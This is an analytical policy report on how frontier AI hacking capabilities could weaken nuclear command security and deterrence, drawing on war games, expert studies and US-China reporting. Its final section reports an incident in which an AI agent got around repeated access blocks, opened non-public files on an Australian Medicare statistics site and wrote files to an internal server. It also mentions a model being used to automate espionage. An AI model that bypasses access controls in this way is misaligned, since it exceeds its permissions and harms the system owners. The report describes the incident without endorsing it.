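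In June, Washington cut off foreign access to Mythos. It did so partly because it feared that a group linked to China had already used the model, according to a Semafor report relayed by O'Brien, though the White House did not confirm this. Preventing theft is a reasonable motive, but other governments could still take the decision as confirmation of what the model can do, because states usually impose such controls on things they regard as weapons. Those governments also lost the chance to test their own software with the model.

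In November 2025, Anthropic accused Beijing of using the company's Claude model to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the United States and China are both testing what frontier models can do in an attack, possibly against each other. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Pentagon can download them and test them against its own systems to help judge the danger. Chinese planners cannot do the same with Mythos, and neither side can examine models that the other has never released.

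### What Chinese officials and experts have said

The clearest evidence that Mythos worried Beijing is an August Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Chinese officials saw Mythos and other American frontier models as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. They feared cyberattacks in general. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* gives a fuller account, which does not mention nuclear command but adds that officials were preparing sanctions and other measures in case Washington acted first.

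American hacking was already a source of tension between the two governments. After the summit in May, President Trump told reporters, again speaking of cyberattacks in general, that Xi Jinping had "talked about attacks that we did in China" and that each country does what the other does. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* calls this acknowledgement unprecedented and infers that Xi turned the conversation to American offensive capabilities.

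China's public criticism has focused on who will control AI. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked a policy paper in which Anthropic urged Washington to slow China's progress. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reports that in August the Chinese commentary account Yuyuantantian wrote that American proposals for "control" would make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry responded publicly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for tighter limits on Chinese AI. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reprinted from the state-run Global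 Times, quotes an expert who called his language "hostile" and "groundless".

Some of the distrust comes from Chinese engineers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, who especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu worried about a society in which a few companies hold most of the resources. His post suggests that many Chinese readers would be slow to believe an American company's promises, though it is not evidence of nuclear fears.

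American and Chinese security experts whose work informs official talks discussed nuclear command at a dialogue in September. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts from both countries warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. This warning is the most direct sign that Chinese specialists take the subject seriously. However, it concerns interference that one side has already noticed, which is a different problem from the worry that a rival's model may have found a flaw without anyone knowing.

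Chinese military researchers have written much more about the threat to the missiles themselves. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* review, published in November, of over a hundred recent Chinese studies. The researchers' main fear was that AI would help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science also thought that AI could shorten American nuclear decisions from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The fear for the missiles' survival would remain even if China's command network were perfectly secure.

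The review still supports part of the wider argument. Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told the *Times* that America's lead in advanced chips adds to Chinese worries. Most of those chips go to commercial data centres, so a civilian advantage already affects how Chinese specialists think about nuclear survival. China also has less margin for error, with about 620 warheads in total, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed.

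Chinese officials have reportedly feared Mythos as a cyber weapon, and Chinese military researchers fear AI as a danger to their missiles. No Chinese official in these accounts says that Mythos could disable China's nuclear command. Their silence is weak evidence that nobody in Beijing fears this, because a government that doubted its own launch network would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

Russia's view is harder to judge. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) shows that Russian state media took up the Chinese complaints about Amodei. But those complaints were about proposed limits on China, and they do not indicate what Russian officials think about American models or the security of their own command system.

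### Reasons a state might stay confident

A government knows far more about its command system than its rivals do. It knows which machines have no outside connection and which orders can travel by cable, and it may reasonably doubt that a model trained on public code could understand equipment that has never been publicly described. Old technology can also help, and Gartzke and Lindsay cite a report that Russia still used punch cards in part of its system. These are good reasons for confidence in the isolated parts, but weaker reasons for confidence in commercial software and components from outside suppliers, because the owners may not know what they have installed.

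Secrecy also makes it harder for a state to convince others that its command system is secure. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that backup systems deter an attacker only if the defender can somehow advertise that its forces would keep working after a cyberattack. Revealing too much detail would help the attacker, so a state may be rightly confident in its command system while a rival still thinks an attack could succeed.

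Another reason to doubt the whole argument is that heads of government do not read technical evaluations such as ExploitBench. But their advisers can understand them, and the Bloomberg report suggests that senior people in Beijing paid attention to Mythos within months. It is less clear that the news reaches the officers responsible for nuclear communications. According to Green and Long, American secrecy rules leave very few people with a full picture of their own and their adversaries' hidden capabilities. If other countries have similar rules, the people who understand a rival's AI may never learn how their own launch network works. Some leaders will therefore miss a real danger, and others will hear an alarming summary from someone who cannot judge whether it applies to their network.

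Defenders can use AI models too, and a government that searches its own code and finds nothing has some reason to be reassured. It has less reason if it lacks access to the most capable models. To take an invented example, suppose a government starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that one serious flaw affects several of its backups. If it searches with a model that would find such a flaw 80% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. With a model that would find the flaw only 40% of the time, the chance falls to about 13%.

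The defensive benefit is therefore greatest for the United States and its close allies, and smallest for a country that cannot use the best American models. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with American models. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the open model GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had already built the stronger Mythos models.

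Uncertainty should also restrain the attacker. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that no leader could be sure an untested attack would work. The defender can reason the same way and conclude that its rival will probably not take the risk. This is the best reason to think that published capabilities alone will not destroy deterrence. The argument is weaker if the attacker has actually found a vulnerability, because the defender would not know about it.

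Some doubt might help, because Gartzke and Lindsay's most dangerous case is a victim who believes that nothing is wrong, and publicity about AI hacking makes that belief less likely. They also suggest that a state which fears its deterrent is incomplete may behave more cautiously. Frontier models could therefore make a state less likely to stand firm when its deterrent is broken, but more likely to panic when it still works. Which effect is larger probably depends on the state. One with many submarines and several independent ways to reach them can tolerate some doubt, but one with a few dozen missiles and two radio links may not be able to.

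War games give some support to the more hopeful view. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* analyses games in which players' fear of their own vulnerabilities mattered less than their overconfidence in the exploits they held. The players were not risking their own cities, and the scenarios gave them specific exploits and vulnerabilities, while a frontier model creates a much vaguer suspicion. Still, the result suggests that leaders may be more dangerous when they trust what their own models have found than when they worry about what a rival's models might find.

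## How states respond when they doubt their deterrent

A government that loses confidence in its command system can make the system more secure, or it can change its arsenal and launch rules so that it relies on the system less. New equipment takes years and a lot of money, but a leader needs only hours to raise an alert level or give a commander permission to launch. The quick options are generally more dangerous, so the danger depends largely on how early the doubt arises and how much the government can spend.

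### Building more and spreading out

A state that fears too few of its weapons would survive a first strike can build more. This does little to help if launch orders never arrive, unless the new weapons receive their orders by a new route. A rival also cannot easily tell whether the extra missiles are meant for retaliation or for a first strike, so it may build more of its own.

Hardening the command system, through stronger bunkers or more secure software, directly addresses the fear that a launch order could be blocked. Its main danger is that new equipment may introduce new flaws. Physical hardening is also losing some of its value because, as Press points out, long-range conventional missiles are becoming accurate enough to destroy hardened targets.

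States that fear a few well-aimed attacks could disable all their launchers and command posts can disperse them, moving them away from their usual bases. But Press notes that dispersal protects weapons from an attack on the leadership only if someone outside the leadership can launch them. A government that disperses its weapons is therefore under pressure to disperse the ability to launch them too, which makes unauthorised use more likely.

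### Changing the launch rules

A state that fears responding too slowly can raise its alert level, but it can then also respond quickly to a false warning. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider describes a crew whose nuclear weapon is on alert when its navigation or data link starts producing errors. The crew might have to decide very quickly whether the errors are the start of an attack.

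Launch on warning is a response to the fear that missiles will be destroyed on the ground. It is a poor response to hacking because the government would depend even more on sensors and computers it has begun to doubt, and would have less time to check them. It makes most sense for a state that trusts its warning system but doubts it could still send orders after an attack.

Pre-delegation is the simplest answer to a blocked launch order, since a commander who already has authority to launch does not need to receive one. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority. No American officer used it, which is some reassurance. However, delegation increases the number of people who could make a fatal mistake, and a commander who has lost contact with the capital may not know whether a cyberattack or a nuclear strike cut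 the connection.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes launch on warning and pre-delegation as parts of a "lean forward" posture, which could also include a lower threshold for nuclear use and more emphasis on striking a rival's nuclear forces first.

### The pressure to strike first

A rival usually has time in peacetime to study a change in posture and ask about it, but in a crisis it may see the same change as preparation for an attack. One of Press's examples is a state that switches on its emergency wartime communications. A government that suspects hackers in its main network has a sound defensive reason to do this, but the switch would look to its rival like preparation for nuclear war.

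A hypothetical calculation shows when a leader might want to strike first. Let *F* be the loss the leader expects from the rival's retaliation to a first strike. Let *W* be the loss if the leader waits and the rival attacks, and *q* the chance of that attack. Assume that waiting causes no loss if the rival does not attack. Striking first then reduces the expected loss only if *q* is greater than *F*/*W*.

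When both sides have secure arsenals, striking first reduces a state's losses only slightly. If the loss from striking first (*F*) is 900 and the loss from waiting and being attacked (*W*) is 1,000, the leader would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming to justify striking first. Doubt about the leader's own command system mainly raises the probability of an attack (*q*), because a rival that can block retaliation has more reason to attack. But even if *q* rises from 5% to 20%, it is still far below 90%.

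An exploit against the rival's command system instead lowers *F*. If the leader believes the exploit would prevent three quarters of the rival's retaliation, *F* falls to 225 and the threshold to about 23%. A leader who held such an exploit and also feared one in the rival's hands would then be close to striking. The calculation leaves out moral restraint and the hope of a negotiated settlement, but it suggests that a leader's confidence in their own exploit could be more dangerous than fear of the rival's.

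### A war game with 580 players

Schneider, with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer of the US Naval War College, tested how people behave in these situations. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), they ran the same war game online and at universities, military colleges and an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The 580 players formed 115 teams. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half were professionals with at least fifteen years' experience. Roughly 15% had expertise in cyber issues, and a similar share had expertise in nuclear issues.

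Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region, declared the region its own and said it would defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen actions.

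The researchers varied only two facts between teams. Some teams had an exploit that would very probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Some read in an intelligence report that the neighbour had a similar exploit against them. The researchers randomly assigned each team one of these conditions, both or neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
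|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, almost 90% of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert, while the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so. One player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported that the rest of the team had "impeached" them as head of government.

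Holding an exploit changed teams' nuclear choices more than fearing one did, and their written plans help explain why. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a plan to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber exploit alone, nineteen combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four did not use it. Many players considered hacking less provocative than bombing because it was covert. The mutual threat did not deter some teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability. They said they used the exploit because they assumed their own system was compromised.

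Vulnerability alone mostly made players more careful. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. No team cited fear of hacking in its plan as a reason for nuclear use.

But many vulnerable teams turned to pre-delegation or automation. One team authorised lower-ranking commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this. Under that order, a hack alone could have started a nuclear war. Schneider and her colleagues support this finding mainly by quoting the teams' plans, so it is less certain how common such choices were.

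### What the game can prove

Few teams used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to roughly six teams with only an exploit and three with both an exploit and a vulnerability. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine teams had an exploit would be about one in 700 by a rough calculation, so the main result is unlikely to be luck. The difference between six teams and three could easily be luck, as could the differences in alert levels in the first scenario.

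The game is good evidence that the exploit changed these players' choices, but weaker evidence of how real governments would act. The researchers deliberately made the exploit extremely powerful, and say such a capability is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised command system with very few backups. Advisers to a real president would probably describe a partial exploit, with many caveats. However, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario, with no information about whether it would work. This suggests people may overestimate such exploits even without an encouraging briefing.

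The game had no opposing team and allowed only one move per scenario, so it could not show whether one country's alert would frighten the other into raising its own. Many analysts expect a crisis to escalate this way.

The reassuring result about vulnerability is also weaker than it seems. Some players held back because they thought their own weapons would not work. A real government might believe that it could launch today but perhaps not tomorrow, which would create much stronger pressure to act. The two countries in the game were equals, so it did not test how a weak state would behave towards a much stronger one.

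### Should retaliation be automatic?

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own "dead hand", an AI-based system that would ensure retaliation even if an attack crippled the command system. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave much less time to respond to a first strike. An enemy that expected automatic retaliation would have less reason to strike first.

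Very few scholars agree with them. Warning systems have produced false alarms before, and there have been too few nuclear attacks to train an AI model on. People also tend to trust computers too much, and a fast system may act before anyone notices its mistake. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped to wipe out enormous sums on the American stock market within minutes. Although the market recovered, the damage from a mistaken nuclear launch could not be undone.

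A more basic problem for a state that fears hacking is that automation replaces the leader who gives the order but still depends on the sensors and links the state already distrusts. An intruder who could previously only block a launch might now be able to cause one. An American dead hand would therefore be a better answer to the threat of an enemy killing the president than to the threat of one hacking the network.

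Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation, in which a state makes its nuclear threats more believable by giving up control over them. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In one version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft. In another, he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In a third, he made the same threat and announced that an AI system would carry it out automatically.

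The first experiment involved 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and 56% did after an explicit threat. Automating the threat raised people's average estimate of that chance by 12 percentage points compared with keeping it under human control. When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% when humans controlled it. But automation also made people think an accidental launch was more likely, by 13 percentage points.

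The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment surveyed 117 members of Parliament, whose views matter more because they are closer to real decisions. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% whether the explicit threat was automated or not. Yet their support for crossing Putin's line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. The researchers suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a computer they could not bargain with, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

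*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls these effects "meaningful but modest" and points out a practical obstacle. Participants in the experiments read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, but a real government could bluff, and it would be very unlikely to show a rival its launch software as proof.

The experiments suggest that automation could make a state somewhat better able to intimidate others. They do not show that automation would deter a first strike, or that a government worried about hacking would choose it. Schwartz and Horowitz think NATO countries should avoid automated launch and that nuclear states should strengthen their second-strike forces instead. Stronger second-strike forces are also the better remedy for hacking, provided they include more reliable ways to receive an order.

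### Calm adaptation and small arsenals

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to answer new threats with countermeasures, as they have before. The Soviet Union did not strike first when the US Navy could track its submarines. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the Navy was quite good at this at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

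Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that leaders dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates, and that armed forces test their systems strictly and want them to work. American policy in 2022 was to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to doubt that a large nuclear state would automate its launches in peacetime because of alarming news about a rival's AI models.

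The Soviet example is only partly reassuring, because Moscow also built Perimeter for fear that an American strike would kill its leaders. A state can avoid panic and still adopt a dangerous system that lasts for decades. Even Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who think deterrence will probably survive, believe AI could encourage arms races and riskier postures, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of their interview.

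Adapting calmly also takes time and money. The United States can plan new satellites and command posts years ahead. North Korea has far less to spend, so pre-delegation, automation and threats are among the few remedies it can afford.

Schneider thinks "a small nudge" about the vulnerability of its command system would be enough for a state like North Korea to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively. She cites its 2022 nuclear law, which allows nuclear use if a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" appears to be coming. In the calculation above, a leader needed to be 90% sure of an attack before striking first. That certainty is very hard to reach in peacetime, but North Korea's leaders could easily reach it in a war they were losing.

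In 2019 Press wrote that it would be surprising if a major conventional war in Korea did not become nuclear, mostly because of what ordinary bombing would do to the North's forces and leadership. Hacking would probably not be the main cause, but a cyberattack might lead leaders to use nuclear weapons sooner by making them think they were about to lose control of them. Schneider notes that studies of real cyber operations, war games and surveys have found little sign that hacking makes crises more violent. However, none of the real operations cut a small nuclear state off from its weapons during a war.

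Larger powers may not always stay calm either. Kashin (2019), a Russian specialist on China's defence industry, warned in *Cyberweapons* that whichever side fell behind in the contest between the United States and China might resort to nuclear threats as its last deterrent. He also thought that a first successful cyberattack could cause panic and provoke a counterstrike, because the victim would fear that its control system was about to fail. No historical case supports this forecast, but it describes a danger that the war game could not test, because the game ended before anyone carried out a cyberattack.

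States with large arsenals are therefore likely to adapt without a crisis if they have several years to do so. There is much less reason to expect this of a state with a small arsenal, and less reason to expect it of any state that discovers a serious flaw during a war.

### Hacking among other fears

Nuclear states are already changing their forces, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with hacking. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia is developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles and underwater drones to get past missile defences, and they expect China to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), attributes American, Chinese and Russian upgrades to gaps that each country sees in its deterrent. Those gaps could include weak command systems, but much of the modernisation he describes consists of larger deployed arsenals and nuclear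 weapons for regional wars, neither of which would repair a hacked network.

The threat of conventional war also strongly influences how states respond. Press points out that almost every major American operation since 1991 has begun with air and missile strikes on radars, communications and leaders. A nuclear state that expects to fight the United States would have reason to disperse its forces or delegate authority even if it faced no threat of hacking. Horowitz thinks AI could strengthen these pressures by speeding up conventional war, since leaders might fear defeat before they had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

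A state may also put its nuclear forces on alert for reasons other than doubt about its deterrent. When Putin placed Russian nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime" early in the invasion of Ukraine, observers widely saw it as an attempt to keep NATO out of the war, not as a sign that he doubted his command system.

Different changes point to different worries:

| Change | Fear it fits best |
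|---|---|
| More warheads, or missiles that evade interception | Missile defence |
| More mobile launchers | Accurate strikes on fixed sites |
| Launch on warning | Destruction of missiles before launch |
| Pre-delegation or automated retaliation | Loss of contact with leaders, whether from bombs or hacking |
| Separately designed backups, manual procedures or a return to analogue equipment | Hacking |

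The changes in the last row would be the clearest evidence that AI hacking had altered a state's nuclear posture. They are also the safest of these responses and the easiest to hide. A rival can photograph new silos and launchers from space, but it may never learn that a government has replaced the software in its radios. Outsiders could notice only the states that respond to hacking with threats, and so underestimate how often states respond sensibly.

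## How an intrusion could be mistaken for the start of a nuclear attack

A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command system during a crisis may have only hours to work out what the intruder wants, and it could easily get the answer wrong. Spying and sabotage begin with the same break-in, so a spy can look like an attacker. Nuclear and conventional forces also share equipment, so an enemy that attacks conventional military communications may damage nuclear ones without meaning to.

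### Why a spy can look like an attacker

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that hacking creates a version of this problem. A country can build a missile at home and deploy it when war comes, but to prepare a precise cyberattack, it usually has to enter the target network long beforehand, study it and adapt its code to what it finds. So even a government that only wants the option of attacking in a future war has to break in during peacetime.

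Governments also break into networks to defend themselves. Buchanan cites documents leaked by Edward Snowden about how the NSA got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned about their tools, past victims and future targets. The defensive motive is even stronger for nuclear networks. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu et al., 2021), a joint study by American and Chinese experts, points out that a state could look inside a rival's command system for signs of a coming nuclear strike, and could be reassured if it found none.

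The victim of an intrusion knows only that somebody has got in, not what they intend to do. The intruder's purpose may also change, because the access that lets a spy copy files often lets a saboteur delete them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) mentions some evidence that the hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 began by spying and only later decided to attack. A government that promised only to spy would therefore struggle to be believed, and would probably lose its access by admitting to the intrusion.

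*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) explains why spying through a network can be more alarming than spying by satellite. A crew that hides a missile launcher under camouflage rarely learns whether a satellite detected the launcher, but a government that finds spyware in its command network knows that some of its defences have failed. Even if its engineers establish that the spyware can only collect information, the flaw that let it in could also let in destructive code until they find and fix the flaw.

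How a government interprets a break-in also depends on what it already fears. China and Russia worry about an American disarming strike, so they might see American spying as preparation for one. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but Acton thinks it could take Chinese or Russian spying as a sign that the other side was about to use nuclear weapons. Levite and colleagues found that Chinese experts tended to underestimate this danger. The experts assumed American officials knew that China's arsenal was too small to disarm the United States, and so would not be greatly alarmed by Chinese spying. That assumption looks weaker now that China's arsenal has grown.

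Russian specialists disagree about how vulnerable their country's nuclear command systems are to cyberattack. Acton cites three experts, one of them a former general in Russia's missile forces, who thought these systems were in all probability safe from hackers because they were isolated. Another influential Russian scholar said cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. An American planner could not safely assume that either view would prevail in Moscow during a crisis.

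### Equipment with two jobs

Entanglement, the use of the same equipment for nuclear and conventional missions, can make an attack look nuclear when the attacker has only conventional aims. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) give several examples in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles and also help defences intercept conventional ones. Russia's warning radars also track objects in space. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

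Suppose China is fighting a conventional war with the United States and wants to disable American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past American defences. American leaders might conclude that China was instead preparing for a nuclear strike on American territory. Acton and colleagues call this "misinterpreted warning", and it could happen even if American leaders were confident that they could retaliate.

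Russia could make the same mistake. If the United States attacked Russian radars to stop Russia from targeting American satellites, Moscow might think that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls conventional operations that degrade nuclear command in this way "incidental attacks". He adds that cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups, so damage to shared equipment now matters more.

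In its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States tried to discourage such attacks by warning that it might respond with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on its command and warning systems. Acton considers this threat disproportionate and thinks an adversary might dismiss it as bluster. An adversary could also attack a satellite or network without knowing it had a nuclear role.

Hacking makes accidents of this kind harder to avoid. A bomb's damage is local, and planners can estimate the chance that it will miss, but malware can spread through connections the attacker doesn't know about. Secrecy makes the connections to nuclear systems especially hard to map. Completely separating nuclear and conventional networks would also be difficult because, as Acton notes, every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, and these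 need links to both command systems. In Schneider's comparison of network designs, shared hubs have the highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use.

In *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa dispute the whole theory. They reject the idea that a state would use its nuclear weapons merely because it might lose them, and point out that countries have often used dual-capable systems in war without causing nuclear escalation. They also think such systems may strengthen deterrence, presumably because an enemy would hesitate to attack them.

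The historical record shows that these weapons are not dangerous simply because they can be used for both nuclear and conventional strikes. American B-52 bombers can carry nuclear weapons and have dropped conventional bombs in several wars, but their targets were in countries without nuclear weapons. The record offers less reassurance about attacks on shared command networks, because no nuclear power has yet fought a long war in which a nuclear-armed enemy systematically attacked its warning and communications systems.

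### One intrusion, from discovery to decision

The two problems could combine, as in this hypothetical case. Country A's intelligence service breaks into a satellite ground station in country B to track B's conventional forces, not knowing that the station also relays nuclear orders. A year later, two military aircraft collide, the two governments blame each other, and B's technicians start checking their networks more carefully than usual.

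They find unfamiliar code on a server. The timing is partly a result of the search, because states look harder for intruders in a crisis and so find more of them, as Buchanan and Cunningham point out. But since the discovery comes three days after the collision, B's leaders may see the code and the collision as parts of the same hostile plan.

The technicians first have to establish whether the problem is an intrusion or a fault. If it is an intrusion, their superiors will want to know who did it, who authorised it, what else it has reached and whether worse is coming. Levite and colleagues doubt that even a long investigation would answer all such questions with certainty.

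The code's behaviour may give clues to the intruder's intent. An intruder who entered after the collision may have wanted to influence the crisis, and one who made little effort to hide may have planned to act soon. A sudden increase in messages between the code and its operators could mean that an attack is near, or that A's government is nervous and wants more intelligence.

The report then goes up to people who know less about networks. The intrusion may look like ordinary espionage to a specialist, but a general may never have seen one described in detail. Buchanan and Cunningham cite Robert Work, an American deputy defense secretary, who described fairly minor operations against the Islamic State as "dropping cyberbombs". The specialist, meanwhile, may not know what the server does for the nuclear forces because that information is secret.

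B's leader could leave the code in place and watch it, or disconnect the station and rely on a backup. The leader could also put forces on alert, attack A's hackers or use conventional weapons. The leader might favor force in order to use a compromised system before it fails, or to warn A to stop. According to research by Rose McDermott that Buchanan and Cunningham cite, anger would make the leader more willing to take risks, while fear would encourage caution.

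Disconnecting the station is probably B's most likely choice, because B can reverse it and can do it without knowing A's motives. But A may misread B's switch to backup communications, as in Press's example, especially if A's leaders don't know about their own service's spying.

### How much one outage should change a leader's mind

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives, can help show how far a leader should trust an alarming sign. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 1% chance that a nuclear first strike is under way, and then an important warning link fails. Such an outage would be 90% likely during a first strike and 2% likely otherwise. The new probability of an attack is:

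(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 31%

In 1,000 crises like this one, ten would involve a first strike, and the link would fail in nine of those ten. It would also fail in about 20 of the 990 crises without a first strike. An attack would therefore have begun in nine of the roughly 29 crises with an outage.

If stray intrusions became common and raised the chance of an innocent outage from 2% to 10%, the 990 crises without an attack would produce 99 outages. Only nine of the 108 total outages, or about 8%, would then mean an attack. Each outage would be much weaker evidence of an attack than before, but innocent outages would be five times as common. To keep the overall risk of a mistaken response the same, leaders would have to be one-fifth as likely to overreact to each one.

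Leaders might not know that innocent outages were no longer rare, in which case they would keep treating each outage as a 31% chance of attack. That is above the 23% threshold at which, in the earlier calculation, a leader with a powerful exploit had reason to strike first, while the correct figure of 8% is well below it.

The leader's starting belief matters at least as much:

| Chance of a first strike before the outage | After the outage, if innocent outages are 2% likely | After the outage, if innocent outages are 10% likely |
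|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 8% |
| 10% | 83% | 50% |

A 1% estimate of the chance of an attack, made before any warning signs appear, would be very high on an ordinary day, but 10% might be reasonable during a war between nuclear powers. During such a war, a fault that operators would routinely repair in peacetime could look like strong evidence of an attack.

No government has good figures for this formula, because nobody has observed a nuclear first strike against a modern command network. The 90% may also be too high, since a skilled attacker might leave the link apparently working. If an attack would cause a visible outage only 30% of the time, the 31% falls to 13%. But a leader who believes this must also treat a network that seems healthy as weaker evidence that no attack is under way.

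### More intruders, fewer clues

AI makes innocent outages and unexplained intrusions more likely, mainly by letting more people break into computer systems. The recent rise in AI-assisted attacks in Britain is an early sign of this. Most of these intruders will never get near a nuclear network, but some may reach a supplier or a commercial communications company that also serves the armed forces. Defenders' models could cause more alarms by finding old intrusions that nobody had noticed. If a government first ran such a search during a crisis, it could mistake an old intrusion for the start of an attack.

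Attribution, or identifying who is behind an intrusion, was already difficult because investigators look for familiar tools and habits, which hackers can fake. Levite and colleagues describe how Russian hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics with code that contained forged signs of North Korean origin. In another case, Russians reportedly took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against organisations in at least 35 countries.

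AI could make such deception easier, because a model that writes code can probably imitate another group's style. Two groups that use the same downloadable model may also leave similar traces without intending to. But models can also help investigators read unfamiliar code much faster, which might let them work out its purpose sooner. Investigators still could not learn who sent the code, or what the sender intended, just from knowing what it does.

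Several rivals of the United States have a reason to enter its nuclear networks, and in a crisis officials would be inclined to blame the one they were already confronting. They made this mistake in February 1998, when the United States discovered hackers in its military networks while it was preparing to bomb Iraq. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

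Investigators had time to discover the truth in 1998. Acton notes that attribution usually becomes more accurate the longer it takes, so leaders in a fast-moving crisis would have to act on the least reliable attribution. He suggests that uncertainty about the culprit might lead them to respond less forcefully, but it might have little effect if they thought the intrusion was the beginning of a disarming attack.

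Automated defence could leave even less time to assess an intrusion. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts whose proposals AsiaOne reported in September, warned that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

Such an exchange could happen only if both governments let software act inside foreign networks without asking a person. US Cyber Command says it would never release a tool without human control. Current models also need longer than minutes to take over an unfamiliar network, and the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. Anyone watching would have time to intervene. They would have much less time if both sides had already prepared their access and only had to activate it.

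### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

An AI agent can also enter systems that nobody told it to enter. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. It reportedly got around repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australian officials said it opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

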